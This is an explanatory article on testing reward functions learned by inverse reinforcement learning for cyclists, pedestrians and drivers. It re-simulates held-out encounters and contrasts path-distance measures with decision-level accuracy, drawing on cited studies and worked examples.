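# Validating a learned reward function by re-simulating held-out interactions: trajectory distance and decision accuracy

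## How a reward function is learned and how a test interaction is regenerated

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer a reward function from recorded behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action, and the methods assume that the recorded person or machine was trying to maximise the total over time. Traffic engineers use IRL to model drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and psychologists use it to characterise individual people. Neither group can observe a person's true reward function, so they check a learned one indirectly. They simulate an agent that pursues the learned reward in encounters that were not used for learning, and compare its behaviour with what the recorded person did.

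Suppose a cyclist rides along a shared path at 4 metres per second, and a pedestrian 20 metres ahead walks towards the bicycle at 1.5 metres per second. If neither changes velocity, they will collide in about 3.6 seconds. The cyclist steers left, passes the pedestrian with a metre between them and returns to the middle of the path. The cyclist could have braked instead. Alsaleh, Hussein and Sayed (2020) studied such encounters in shared spaces and found that people avoid each other by changing speed or direction, depending on how crowded the space is and how much room they have.

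The state, at any instant, is everything the model keeps track of: here, the positions and velocities of both people. The action is what the cyclist controls, an acceleration and a rate of turn, which the model might update ten times a second. The reward function is often a weighted sum of features: so much for making progress, minus something for leaving the middle of the path, minus rather more for coming close to the pedestrian. The researcher chooses the features and the learning supplies the weights. Since the cyclist has the whole encounter to get through, the agent maximises the sum of rewards along the way, with each later reward shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

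R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount γ strongly affects how early the agent reacts. At ten steps a second, a collision five seconds ahead keeps about 60 per cent of its weight with γ = 0.99 but only half of one per cent with γ = 0.9, so an agent with the lower value will ride on as if the path were empty until the pedestrian is very near. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A crude example is "steer left whenever someone is within 15 metres and the left side is free."

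### Inferring the reward from recordings

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from recorded behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts IRL with behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded actions directly, without a reward function. Most IRL algorithms repeatedly work out how an agent with the current reward would behave, then adjust the reward so that this behaviour moves closer to the recordings. This requires a planning model, the assumption or algorithm that turns a reward function into behaviour, including how far ahead the agent looks and how noisily it chooses. A recorded swerve is evidence of what a cyclist wants only under some assumption about how cyclists choose their movements based on what they want.

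Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a planning model that much later work builds on. The probability of a whole path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward:

P(path) = exp(total reward of the path) / Z

Z is the sum of the same exponentials over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to one. If a cyclist can only swerve, brake or ride straight on, with rewards of 2, 1 and −1, the model gives these paths probabilities of 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and an occasional clumsy choice is consistent with the model. Learning adjusts the weights to make the recorded paths as probable as possible. If real cyclists keep further from pedestrians than the model predicts, the penalty on closeness grows. The adjustment stops when the model's expected feature totals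 match the recorded ones. Many distributions over paths would match them, and the name refers to the rule of picking the one least committed to any particular path.

Summing over all paths is feasible on a road map but not for a bicycle that can take any position and speed. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) replaced the sum with a classifier, the discriminator, which learns to tell a policy's simulated behaviour from the recordings. Its estimate of the probability that a given step came from a recording has a fixed form, D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy gives to the action and f is a learned function. Each round collects new simulated trajectories, retrains the discriminator, converts its output into a reward, log D − log(1 − D), and improves the policy on that reward.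 Once the policy behaves like the recordings, the discriminator can do no better than output one half, and D equals one half only if exp(f) equals π(a|s), so f still carries information about which actions are better than others. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is similar, but its discriminator lacks this fixed form, so when its output reaches one half everywhere, it leaves a policy but no usable reward. Fu and colleagues also split f into a reward estimate and a term that depends only on the states before and after the step, because adding such a term to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

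### Why the learned reward needs a test

In an artificial benchmark, the researcher wrote the true reward function and can compare the learned one with it. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that this is rarely possible outside benchmarks. The common substitute, which the paper calls the "rollout method" and traces back to the earliest work on IRL, is to train a policy on the learned reward and then examine its rollouts. A rollout is a simulation in which the agent acts step by step from a starting situation, and its actions affect the situations it faces next.

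A good fit to the training recordings cannot replace regenerating the interaction. Fit measures how probable the recorded behaviour is under the model, and a step-by-step fit measures this from situations the recorded person was in. An agent that chooses its own actions soon leaves those situations. If it steers a few centimetres wide in the first second, its next action starts from a state that no recording contains, and the action after that starts from a state even less like the recorded ones.

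Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, show that a simulated agent can behave very differently from the driver whose reward function it uses. They learned a separate reward function from each of 3,279 lane changes filmed by drones on German highways, then put each agent back at the start of the same scene with perfect knowledge of where every neighbouring car would go. More than 41 per cent of the agents crashed or left the road, which none of the drivers had done. This is partly because the learning method allows for suboptimal driving, whereas the simulated agent maximises the learned reward. The agents also planned only a fifth of a second ahead, so the reward functions may not be the only cause of the failures.

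### The test, step by step

The researcher first divides the recordings into a training part and a held-out part. The more strictly the two are separated, the newer the test encounters are to the model. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) cuts each driver's passage along a stretch of US Highway 101 into 50 five-second windows, then randomly assigns 35 to training and 15 to testing. A passage lasts only 50 to 70 seconds, so the windows must overlap, and nearly every test window shares some seconds of driving with a training window. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) separates the two parts more strictly. It uses recordings of a street-crossing game (52 players) and a highway-overtaking game (47 players), and withholds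 8 of the 40 shared street maps and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios entirely from training. Siebinga and colleagues had no held-out part and reused the training scenes, a set-up they present as a best case for the model.

Researchers then learn the reward function from the training data alone, though they usually set some parts of it by hand. Huang and colleagues fixed the weight on collisions at −10 because this made the model more accurate than a learned weight did, and Siebinga and colleagues took each driver's highest recorded speed as the speed that driver wanted. Learning can also fail. In the German data, it found no solution for 2,302 of the 5,581 lane changes, so those drivers were left out of the test.

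The planning model is then used again to derive a policy from the reward function. Ziebart and colleagues give an example of how much the choice of model can matter. Three routes lead from A to B and all earn the same reward, but two of them share their first stretch. The maximum-entropy model assigns each route a probability of one third. A model that assigns probabilities one action at a time gives the separate route one half and the other two one quarter each.

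Adversarial IRL trains a policy along with the reward. Using that policy in the test is convenient, but it makes it unclear how much of the result is due to the reward, because the policy was trained while the reward was still changing and may behave in ways that training on the final reward would not reproduce. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) avoids this problem by training new agents on the learned reward in poker and standard control tasks. It could then track the agents' progress using each task's own score, which is not available for a recording of a shared path.

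To start the cyclist simulation, the researcher copies the positions and velocities of both people from the first moment of a held-out encounter. The agent picks an acceleration and a rate of turn, the simulator calculates the bicycle's movement over the next tenth of a second, and the agent picks again from its new position. This repeats until the simulation has lasted as long as the recording. Some studies plan the movement by direct optimisation. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian–robot Coordination*, for example, Gonon and Billard (2023) tried to reproduce test examples of crowd motion by optimising the learned cost function, which is a reward function with its sign reversed.

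Two measures compare the simulated interaction with the recorded one. Trajectory-level distance measures how far the simulated path lies from the recorded path, usually in metres. Decision-level accuracy is the share of test encounters in which the agent makes the same high-level choice as the recorded person, in this case to swerve left, swerve right or brake. The two measures correspond loosely to a distinction that Siebinga and colleagues take from driving research, between operational behaviour (how a driver carries out a manoeuvre, including timing, speed and gaps) and tactical behaviour (which manoeuvre the driver makes).

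In an early test of this kind, Ziebart and colleagues collected over 100,000 miles of position data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They learned one reward function from a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the most likely route for each of the remaining 7,403, given its start and end points. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the real one, and in 53 per cent of trips at least 90 per cent of the distance matched. Predicting the fastest route instead gave 72.4 and 43 per cent. The learned reward therefore improved the predictions, though any sensible route planner would have achieved most of the average overlap.

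### Choices that change what the test measures

Simulating a close encounter, unlike simulating a taxi route, requires deciding how the other people respond. The simplest method is replay, in which one agent is simulated and everyone else repeats their recorded movements. If the simulated cyclist brakes where the real one swerved, the replayed pedestrian will still dodge a bicycle that is no longer coming, or walk into one that has stopped.

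Huang and colleagues used a compromise in which neighbouring cars follow their recorded paths until the simulated car gets too close, then brake according to a car-following formula. When they switched this reaction off, the average error for a single reward function shared by all drivers fell from 2.23 to 2.16 metres on the training windows but rose from 2.68 to 3.17 metres on the test windows. Their explanation is that when neighbours cannot react, some feasible manoeuvres appear to cause crashes, so the learning misjudges the options that the driver turned down.

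Simulating the cyclist and pedestrian together avoids the problem of a pedestrian who doesn't react to the cyclist. In *Development of a multi-agent based simulation model for cyclist-pedestrian interactions* (2021), Mah'd Alsaleh learned reward functions for cyclists and pedestrians both one agent at a time and jointly, and found that the joint approach predicted their behaviour and evasive manoeuvres significantly more accurately. But joint simulation makes errors harder to diagnose, because if the cyclist and pedestrian pass on the wrong sides, either reward function may be at fault.

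Another choice is whether the simulation takes a probabilistic policy's most likely action at every step or samples one according to the probabilities. This choice can make the same policy look reckless or overcautious. Kim and colleagues ran behaviour-cloned policies in the crossing game both ways. The human players got across in 51.9 per cent of the held-out episodes. The cloned policies succeeded 13.6 percentage points less often than the players when actions were sampled, and 7.5 points more often when the most likely action was taken. Sampling reproduced the players' mix of actions better, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points in the frequency of each action, compared with 9.2 when the most likely action was taken. Neither setting is right in general, but a result is hard to interpret if the setting isn't reported.

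The agent may also only choose from a limited set of paths. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the simulator generates about 30 smooth five-second paths from the starting state, each combining a target speed and a lane, and the reward function only ranks them. The reported error is the distance at the final moment between the real car and the nearest of the three top-ranked paths. This is an easier test than a free rollout because the agent cannot make a mistake that is not among the generated paths, and only the closest of its top three choices counts. The study leaves open whether the learned reward could control an agent step by step.

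Next-action accuracy, which requires no rollout, is the share of recorded moments at which the model's most likely next action is the one the person took. Every prediction starts from a recorded state, so errors never accumulate. The measure takes little compute and uses every moment of the data, but most moments on a road involve no decision. In the highway game studied by Kim and colleagues, players left the controls alone in 79.4 per cent of held-out moments, so a model that always predicts "no action" would score 0.794. Behaviour cloning scored exactly that, while the best model with a learned reward scored only 0.718.

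In the crossing game, one comparison model was a simple rule that drew its actions from a table according to the time to collision, which is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present velocity. It predicted the player's next action in 48.5 per cent of moments. When run on its own, it used each action about as often as people do, but it almost never got across the street.

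Researchers disagree about what a successful comparison establishes. Some consider the distance between simulated and recorded paths the best evidence, because it covers every moment of the encounter and does not depend on a predefined list of manoeuvres. Siebinga and colleagues argue that reproducing the decision matters more, because an agent can stay close to the recorded path and still hit somebody. Gleave and colleagues take the more sceptical position that reproducing behaviour does not validate the reward function at all, since many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour in any one setting.

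## The case for measuring the distance between simulated and recorded paths

A cyclist's full path, with a time for every position, shows whether the cyclist swerved left, swerved right or braked, but the path cannot be recovered from the decision alone. An agent that reproduced every recorded path exactly would therefore make every decision correctly and match the speeds and gaps as well. The main argument for testing a learned reward by path distance is that a perfect score would leave no visible difference between the simulated person and the recorded one. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes a divergence between the expert's and the learned policy's distributions over trajectories as "a natural measure of imitation", and treats error in the reward itself as a separate quantity.

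No real model scores perfectly, so an imperfect score has to be useful too. Distance helps here because it is in metres, which anyone can compare with the size of a road. The lanes in the Highway 101 recordings that Huang and colleagues used are 3.66 metres wide. A sideways error of 2 metres would leave a car straddling a lane marking, while the same error lengthwise is less than half a car's length. A total reward has no such scale, because a reward of 5 means nothing outside the model that produced it.

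Error can also be measured in physical units for movements outside traffic. Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned cost functions for people's reaching movements. Letting the weights change during the movement lowered the root mean square error, a kind of average deviation, by an average of 27 per cent compared with the baseline. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a test that used weights learned from one person's reaching to predict another person's joint positions and velocities. The error was of the same order of magnitude as for the first person's own movements, but the test included only one other person.

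Measuring the distance between paths requires no labels, whereas scoring decisions requires a researcher to list the possible manoeuvres and assign every recording to one of them. This is awkward for a cyclist who slows slightly and drifts slightly left, and sometimes no sensible list exists. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled visitors wandering among 13 exhibits in a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. They learned reward functions from 18 recorded visits, used 4 more for validation and kept the last 4 for testing. For each test visit, they ran the learned policy ten times from the visitor's starting point and averaged the distances. Their preferred reward function, which has 15 parameters, came closer to the real visits than a neural network with 1,601. Four test visits are very few, but a distance can still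 separate models that behave slightly differently, while the share of correct decisions over four visits could take only five values.

Trajectory distance can compare any two models that produce a sequence of positions, including a learned reward, a car-following formula and a neural network. Fewer models provide a likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the recorded behaviour. In the taxi study by Ziebart and colleagues, only two of the five route predictors assigned probabilities to whole routes, so the other three have no likelihood score. But all five predicted a route that the researchers could compare with the real trip.

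A common scale also lets researchers measure how much each part of a reward function contributes. When Huang and colleagues removed the term that penalises a driver for making others brake, the error on test windows rose from 2.07 to 2.20 metres for reward functions learned from one driver each, and from 2.68 to 3.41 metres for a reward function shared by all drivers. The term evidently matters more when the model cannot adapt to the individual driver.

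Finally, measuring distance in a rollout exposes errors that build up. Suppose the simulated cyclist accelerates by 0.1 metres per second squared more than the real one did at every step. This would barely lower next-action accuracy, but in a rollout the position error grows as ½ × 0.1 × t², reaching 5 centimetres after one second and 1.25 metres after five. *Snapshot* (2024), a study of pedestrian prediction, treats the error at the final moment as a measure of this accumulation.

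### The measures and what each one ignores

"Distance between paths" covers a family of measures. Let pₜ be the recorded position at moment t, qₜ the simulated position at the same moment, and T the number of moments. The simplest measures compare a single coordinate, such as the recorded sideways offset yₜ and the simulated offset zₜ:

mean absolute error = (1/T) Σ |yₜ − zₜ|

root mean square error = √[ (1/T) Σ (yₜ − zₜ)² ]

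Root mean square error gives large errors more weight than mean absolute error does, because it squares them. Four errors of 0.5 metres give 0.5 metres on both measures. One error of 2 metres and three of zero give the same mean absolute error, but a root mean square error of 1 metre. Either measure, if calculated on only one coordinate, misses errors in the other. For example, measuring only sideways error would miss that a simulated cyclist is too far back.

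Traffic and pedestrian studies more often use the straight-line distance between the two positions:

average displacement error = (1/T) Σ ‖pₜ − qₜ‖

final displacement error = ‖p_T − q_T‖

The average counts every moment equally, whether or not the cyclist is near the pedestrian at the time. The final error depends only on the last moment. In the museum, visitors leave through the door they came in by, so a simulated visitor who stood still at the entrance would have a final error close to zero. Rusu and colleagues also report the average error, which would reveal this. The same names can also refer to different calculations. According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, some studies add the forward and sideways errors together instead of taking the straight-line distance, and others average the squared distance. Two published errors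 in "metres" may therefore measure different things.

Both displacement errors penalise an agent for being in the right place at the wrong time. Other measures compare the shapes of the paths and drop the clock. The Hausdorff distance takes each point on one path, finds the nearest point on the other, and keeps the largest of these gaps in either direction:

Hausdorff distance = max( maxₚ min_q ‖p − q‖, max_q minₚ ‖p − q‖ )

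*TopoDiffuser* (2025), which presents a model for predicting a vehicle's path, uses it as a measure of the worst geometric deviation. It ignores timing, speed and order, so a cyclist who rode the recorded line backwards would score zero. It also ignores every deviation except the largest, which makes it vulnerable to a single bad position reading. The modified Hausdorff distance softens this by averaging the nearest-point gaps in each direction before taking the larger of the two averages:

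modified Hausdorff distance = max( meanₚ min_q ‖p − q‖, mean_q minₚ ‖p − q‖ )

Dynamic time warping keeps the order of the points but stretches or compresses time. It pairs the points of the two paths from start to finish, and may pair one point with several but may never skip a point or go backwards. The score is the smallest total distance that any such pairing can achieve:

dynamic time warping = min over pairings Σ ‖pᵢ − qⱼ‖

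It therefore ignores timing and speed. The total also tends to grow with the number of points, so a long recording can score worse than a short one even if the paths are equally close.

The best-of-k measures apply when a model offers several predictions. They compute the average or final displacement error of each of k simulated paths and keep the smallest:

best-of-k average error = min( average error of path 1, …, average error of path k )

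These measures ignore all the other guesses. *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (2019), another survey, notes that they encourage a model to cover several possible courses of action, whereas averaging over all the guesses favours models whose guesses vary little. But these measures also give an advantage to models that make more guesses, so *Snapshot* scores only each model's most likely path.

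The cyclist on the shared path shows how far these measures can disagree. A cyclist riding at 4 metres per second passes five points, spaced 2 metres apart along the path, at half-second intervals. The real cyclist's sideways offsets at these points are 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 metres. One simulated cyclist rides straight on and hits the pedestrian. Another swerves by the same amounts to the other side and passes safely. A third loses half a second at the start, then follows the recorded line exactly.

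The first cyclist's errors are the recorded offsets, and their mean is (0 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 5 = 0.4 metres. The second cyclist's errors are twice as large, so their mean is 0.8 metres. The third cyclist is 2.06 metres from the recorded position at four of the five moments, which gives an average displacement error of 1.65 metres. All values below are in metres, and the last three measures compare the complete paths.

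| Measure | Rides into the pedestrian | Passes on the other side | Right line, half a second late | What the measure ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, sideways | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | Position along the path |
| Root mean square error, sideways | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.45 | Position along the path |
| Average displacement error | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.65 | When the errors occur |
| Final displacement error | 0 | 0 | 2.06 | All but the last moment |
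| Hausdorff distance | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 | Timing, speed, order, all but the largest gap |
| Modified Hausdorff distance | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 | Timing, speed, order |
| Dynamic time warping (total) | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0 | Timing, speed |

The final error is zero for both the collision and the safe pass on the other side, and every other measure ranks the collision as the better imitation. The formulas contain no term for the pedestrian, so half a metre of error in open space scores the same as half a metre that ends in a crash. A best-of-three score could hide the problem entirely, since a model whose guesses were straight on, left and right would score zero.

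Someone who favours path distance can reply that an error of 0.4 metres is not small, because it equals the average size of the swerve. The cyclist who rides straight on has reproduced none of the manoeuvre. *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* lists a variant that counts only the curved parts of a path. If only the three displaced points count, the errors rise to 0.67 metres for the collision and 1.33 metres for the safe pass. This makes the failure more visible, but the collision still scores better than the safe pass. The better reply is to report a collision count alongside the distance.

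The late cyclist's average displacement error is four times that of the collision, but the Hausdorff distance is zero. Neither measure is wrong, because half a second may decide who goes first at a crossing but make no difference on an empty path. *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* advises choosing a measure to suit the application, not the method under test, and warns against relying only on shape-based measures where speeds vary a lot.

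### From simple rules to hand-tuned rewards and neural networks

A distance means little without a baseline scored on the same encounters. The studies that test learned rewards this way have used quite different baselines, and some held out their test data more strictly than others.

Early work compared learned rewards with simple rules. Ziebart and colleagues withheld whole taxi trips, though the same drivers and streets could appear in both the training and test sets. They tested their model against the fastest-route rule and against other ways of learning from the same trips. Their model reached 78.8 per cent shared distance, while a method that looks for weights under which the recorded routes score better than the alternatives by a margin reached 75.3 per cent, and a model that assigns probabilities one turn at a time reached 77.3 per cent. The differences were statistically significant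 but modest. Shared distance is cruder than the measures above because it counts a parallel street one block away as just as wrong as a detour across the city.

Huang and colleagues studied movements within a lane instead of routes, and reported error in metres instead of percentages. They tested 100 vehicles, half of which changed lanes. The mean final error was 2.07 metres for reward functions learned from each driver and 2.68 metres for one shared across drivers. The mean error was 4.50 metres for a pair of standard traffic formulas, one for following the car ahead and one for changing lanes, and 4.99 metres when assuming constant velocity.

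The comparison with the formulas favours the learned rewards, because each formula-based model had one guess and the learned rewards had three, of which only the closest counted. Two candidate paths in the same lane whose target speeds differ by 1 metre per second end about 2.5 metres apart after five seconds, so three neighbouring guesses cover about 5 metres of road. The personal reward functions' lead over the formulas is 2.4 metres, roughly the distance between one candidate and the next. Some of that lead must come from the learned rewards, since a bad ranking would put the three guesses in the wrong place, but the published averages do not separate this from the effect of the extra guesses.

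The comparison between personal and shared rewards is fairer in this respect because both had three guesses, but each driver's training and test windows overlap, which favours the personal functions. The shared function was learned from 150 windows of 20 vehicles, so it used no data from at least 80 of the 100 test drivers. The personal functions also depended more on knowing what the neighbouring cars would do. When the researchers replaced the neighbours' recorded movements with forecasts, the personal error rose to 2.32 metres and the shared error rose less, to 2.72 metres, so the advantage of personal learning fell from about 0.6 to 0.4 metres.

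#### Hand-tuned rewards

A stronger baseline is a reward function that an engineer has tuned by hand, because it runs in the same planner and produces the same kinds of path. *Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison using recordings of a human driving a prototype vehicle. The planner generates about 4,000 manoeuvres in each planning cycle and picks the one with the highest reward. On stretches of road not used for training, learning that started from the hand-tuned weights reduced the mean distance to the human drive by 22 per cent on a straight segment and 4 per cent on a curvy one. Learning that started from random weights reduced it by 73 and 43 per cent, but those figures are relative to the random weights, which any sensible reward function should beat.

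The test used held-out roads but contained no interactions. The researchers recorded static scenes and switched off the recognition of other road users. They also returned the vehicle to the human's recorded position after every planning cycle, so an error in one cycle could not grow over the next. The distance combined position with heading and weighted later moments differently, so the percentages are easier to interpret than the raw values. The learned reward functions specialised in straight or curvy roads, whereas the expert had tuned one for driving in general, so a gain of 4 per cent on curves is modest.

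The same study offers some evidence that path distance is correlated with reward. During training, the difference in total reward between the planner's manoeuvres and the human's shrank by 67 per cent on curvy segments and 63 per cent on straight ones, while the expected distance shrank by 54 and 44 per cent respectively. Rosbach and colleagues take this as support for a high correlation between distance and reward. However, the reward values came from the learned reward function, and the training was designed to raise the reward of manoeuvres close to the human's. The correlation therefore shows that the training worked as intended, but it does not show that the human had this reward function.

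Kurzer, Bitzer and Zöllner (2022), in *Learning Reward Models for Cooperative Trajectory Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied interactions in which several vehicles must merge or make room for one another. For each of six scenarios, they used a planning algorithm to generate 50 "expert" paths, then scored each simulated path by its distance to the three nearest. A linear reward function lowered the mean distance by 0.39 metres, and a small neural network by 1.06 metres, compared with a reward function that had taken days to tune by hand.

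One scenario accounts for much of the second figure. Without it, the neural network's average gain is 0.56 metres, although the network improved on the baseline in all six scenarios. In a scenario where one vehicle changes lane to let another merge, the linear function did worse than the baseline by 1.54 metres and caused collisions in an additional 5 per cent of paths. Distance and safety both worsened in that case, but they need not change together. Across the six scenarios, the learned functions came closer to the expert paths even though their vehicles reached the desired lane slightly less often.

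These results are not validation on held-out human behaviour, because the experts were simulated and the comparison paths were also used for learning. Scoring against the three nearest of 50 paths is also lenient. It does not penalise an agent for choosing a different expert solution from the same scenario, which is reasonable where several solutions are good. However, an agent that always copied one solution would score as well as one that reproduced the whole range.

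#### Dense crowds

Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*, tested their method in the hardest setting and against the strongest baselines. They recorded pedestrians with a laser scanner at a busy campus intersection and learned a separate reward function for each person in a scene. They then used a dynamic-game solver to simulate everyone together, with each agent pursuing its own reward while reacting to the others.

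On this dataset, called Speedway, the average displacement error was 0.26 metres and the final error was 0.60. Single-agent maximum-entropy IRL, which gives everyone the same reward function, had errors of 0.40 and 0.80 metres. The learned rewards also beat neural networks built only to predict paths. The lowest average error among those networks was 0.29 metres, and the lowest final error, from a different network, was 0.68. Path distance makes this comparison possible because the networks' output is in the same units, even though they have no reward function or list of manoeuvres. On five older and sparser pedestrian datasets, the method was competitive with the best networks but did not lead overall.

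On Speedway, the paper's table shows average error 35 per cent lower and final error 25 per cent lower than single-agent IRL, although the abstract reports more than a twofold improvement. The improvement exceeds a factor of two on some of the sparser datasets and in the mean over all six, where the average error is 0.23 metres, compared with 0.50 metres for single-agent IRL.

A more serious question is whether the Speedway test data were properly held out. After cleaning the data, the researchers had 20 walking paths, five in each of four directions. They combined paths from three directions at a time, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 scenes for each of four combinations of directions, or 500 in all, and used a 60–40 split. Each walker appears in 25 of the 125 scenes for every combination that includes their direction. The paper describes no split by walker, and if the researchers split the data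 by scene, almost every walker in the test scenes also appeared in training. Also, unless all the walkers crossed at the same time, many of the combined groups never met, so the recorded paths in those groups don't include reactions to the other people in the simulated scene.

The Speedway comparison has no constant-velocity baseline either, even though the method assumes that people mostly walk in straight lines at a steady speed. Readers therefore can't compare its error of 0.26 metres with that of a straight-line prediction. Chandra and colleagues do improve on the usual practice by also plotting the share of simulated paths whose error falls below each threshold. This shows whether the mean of 0.26 metres comes from uniformly small errors or from many near-perfect paths and a few very bad ones.

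## The case for checking whether the simulated person makes the same decision

Many encounters on the road end in one of a few distinct ways. A driver yields or goes, a cyclist swerves or brakes, and one of the two people passes first. Decision-level tests check these choices because safety often depends on them, whereas path distance doesn't measure the consequences of an error. The cyclist on the shared path can pass the pedestrian safely on the left or the right, but a path halfway between the two would hit the pedestrian.

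The choices also matter because other people respond to them. A driver brakes if a pedestrian steps off the kerb and keeps going if the pedestrian waits. If a simulated pedestrian steps out 20 centimetres to the left of the recorded spot, the driver's response will hardly change. But if the simulated pedestrian waits when the real one crossed, the rest of the interaction will be different, and comparing positions second by second no longer means much.

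The psychologist John Michon set out the distinction between tactical and operational behaviour in his 1985 three-level description of driving. The other level, strategic, covers the plan for the trip, such as the route. The taxi study by Ziebart and colleagues predicted routes, so it tested strategic choices. Decision accuracy in close encounters tests tactical choices, whereas path distance mixes tactical and operational errors in one number.

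Tactical choices help identify the reward function because they show what a person gave up to get something else. Suppose a pedestrian can either cross in front of a car that is g seconds away or wait 4 seconds for it to pass. The reward function subtracts k/g for the danger of crossing and c for each second of waiting. The pedestrian crosses if k/g is less than 4c, or equivalently if k/c is less than 4g. A pedestrian who crosses when the gap is 3 seconds must have a k/c below 12, and one who waits when the gap is 2 seconds must have a k/c above 8. If the reward function has the right form, a model that gets both decisions right puts k/c, the weight of danger relative to delay, between 8 and 12. A drift of 10 centimetres while crossing reveals almost nothing about this ratio.

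These gaps differ between pedestrians and cyclists. Alozi (2023), in *Steering the Future*, studied how both groups behave around automated vehicles in six US cities. The average gap they accepted at crossings rose with the vehicle's speed, from a minimum of about 2.9 seconds for pedestrians and 2 seconds for cyclists. A reward function that made both groups switch from waiting to crossing at the same gap would produce wrong decisions for at least one of them.

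Psychological models of road users give another reason to focus on decisions. *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration* models drivers and pedestrians as occasionally adjusting their speed, and choosing each adjustment by estimating the value of the alternatives. If people do move this way, their preferences affect their behaviour mainly when they make an adjustment. Much of the path in between would then only carry out earlier adjustments, but an average path error weights it as heavily as the moments of choice.

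The path also omits some of what people consider when they decide. In *Quantifying the Role of Kinematic and Behavioral Features in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction*, Noonan, Gershon and colleagues (2025) used IRL to estimate which features mattered when drivers met pedestrians. Pedestrians' pauses, changes in acceleration and time gaps were important at designated crossings, while distances and mutual gaze mattered more elsewhere. A list of positions doesn't record gaze, so a researcher can detect its effect only in what people do next, most plainly in who gives way.

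### Reading a decision off a path

Recorded paths are not labelled with decisions, so researchers need a rule for labelling them. The rule needs categories that do not overlap and together cover every case. Alozi uses four: a change of speed, a change of direction, both, or neither. These follow from the two ways of avoiding a collision that Alsaleh and colleagues observed in shared spaces. The rule also needs a time window. Alozi looks at acceleration and rate of turn within three seconds of the moment the two road users pass each other.

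Thresholds then separate a manoeuvre from ordinary wobble. For the cyclist on the shared path, a researcher might count a sideways movement of more than 0.5 metres as a swerve, and a drop in speed of more than 0.5 metres per second as braking. If there is no category for doing both, the rule needs an order of precedence. Suppose the real cyclist slows by 1 metre per second and moves 0.6 metres sideways, while the simulated cyclist slows by 0.9 metres per second and moves 0.2 metres sideways. If braking takes precedence, both cyclists braked and the model is right. If swerving takes precedence, the real cyclist swerved and the simulated one braked, so the model is wrong. The model is also wrong if "both" is a separate category.

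Researchers have to use the same rule to label the decision in the recording and in the simulation. If they labelled the recordings by eye and the simulations by formula, some of the mismatches would come from the labelling. Even with a shared rule, tracking noise in the recorded positions can push a path over a threshold, and simulated positions usually don't have this noise. Alozi smooths the speeds and accelerations to reduce it.

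Decision labels rank the three simulated cyclists differently than path distance did. The cyclist who rides straight into the pedestrian fails. The cyclist who swerves to the other side fails if left and right are separate categories, but passes if "swerve" is a single category. The cyclist who follows the correct path half a second late passes. A swerve too late to avoid the pedestrian would get the same label. This is one reason Siebinga and colleagues check how a driver carries out a manoeuvre as well as which manoeuvre the driver chooses.

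Changing the threshold for what counts as a swerve can change the score even if every path stays the same. The table below shows how far the real and simulated cyclists moved sideways, in metres, in five invented encounters. The last three columns show whether their labels match when a swerve means moving more than 0.3, 0.5 or 0.75 metres.

| Encounter | Real | Simulated | Over 0.3 m | Over 0.5 m | Over 0.75 m |
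|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.70 | Match | Match | Mismatch |
| B | 0.80 | 0.55 | Match | Match | Mismatch |
| C | 0.60 | 0.40 | Match | Mismatch | Match |
| D | 0.35 | 0.45 | Match | Match | Match |
| E | 0.10 | 0.20 | Match | Match | Match |
| Accuracy | | | 100% | 80% | 60% |

The simulated cyclist swerves too little in encounters A to C, but the score at the lowest threshold doesn't reflect this at all. A researcher who chooses the threshold after seeing the simulations can therefore choose the score too. Fixing the threshold in advance prevents this, and reporting the score at several thresholds shows how much it depends on the threshold.

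Thresholds also determine how common each decision is. *How Do Human-Driven Vehicles Avoid Pedestrians in Interactive Environments?* sorted 98 encounters with a single crossing pedestrian by how hard the driver slowed down. Drivers did not decelerate in 38.8 per cent of the encounters, and decelerated mildly in 8.2 per cent, moderately in 36.7 per cent and severely in 16.3 per cent. Drivers therefore braked in 61 per cent of encounters if any deceleration counts as braking, 53 per cent if only moderate or severe deceleration counts, and 16 per cent if only severe deceleration counts. A model that never brakes would be correct in 39, 47 or 84 per cent of encounters under these three definitions.

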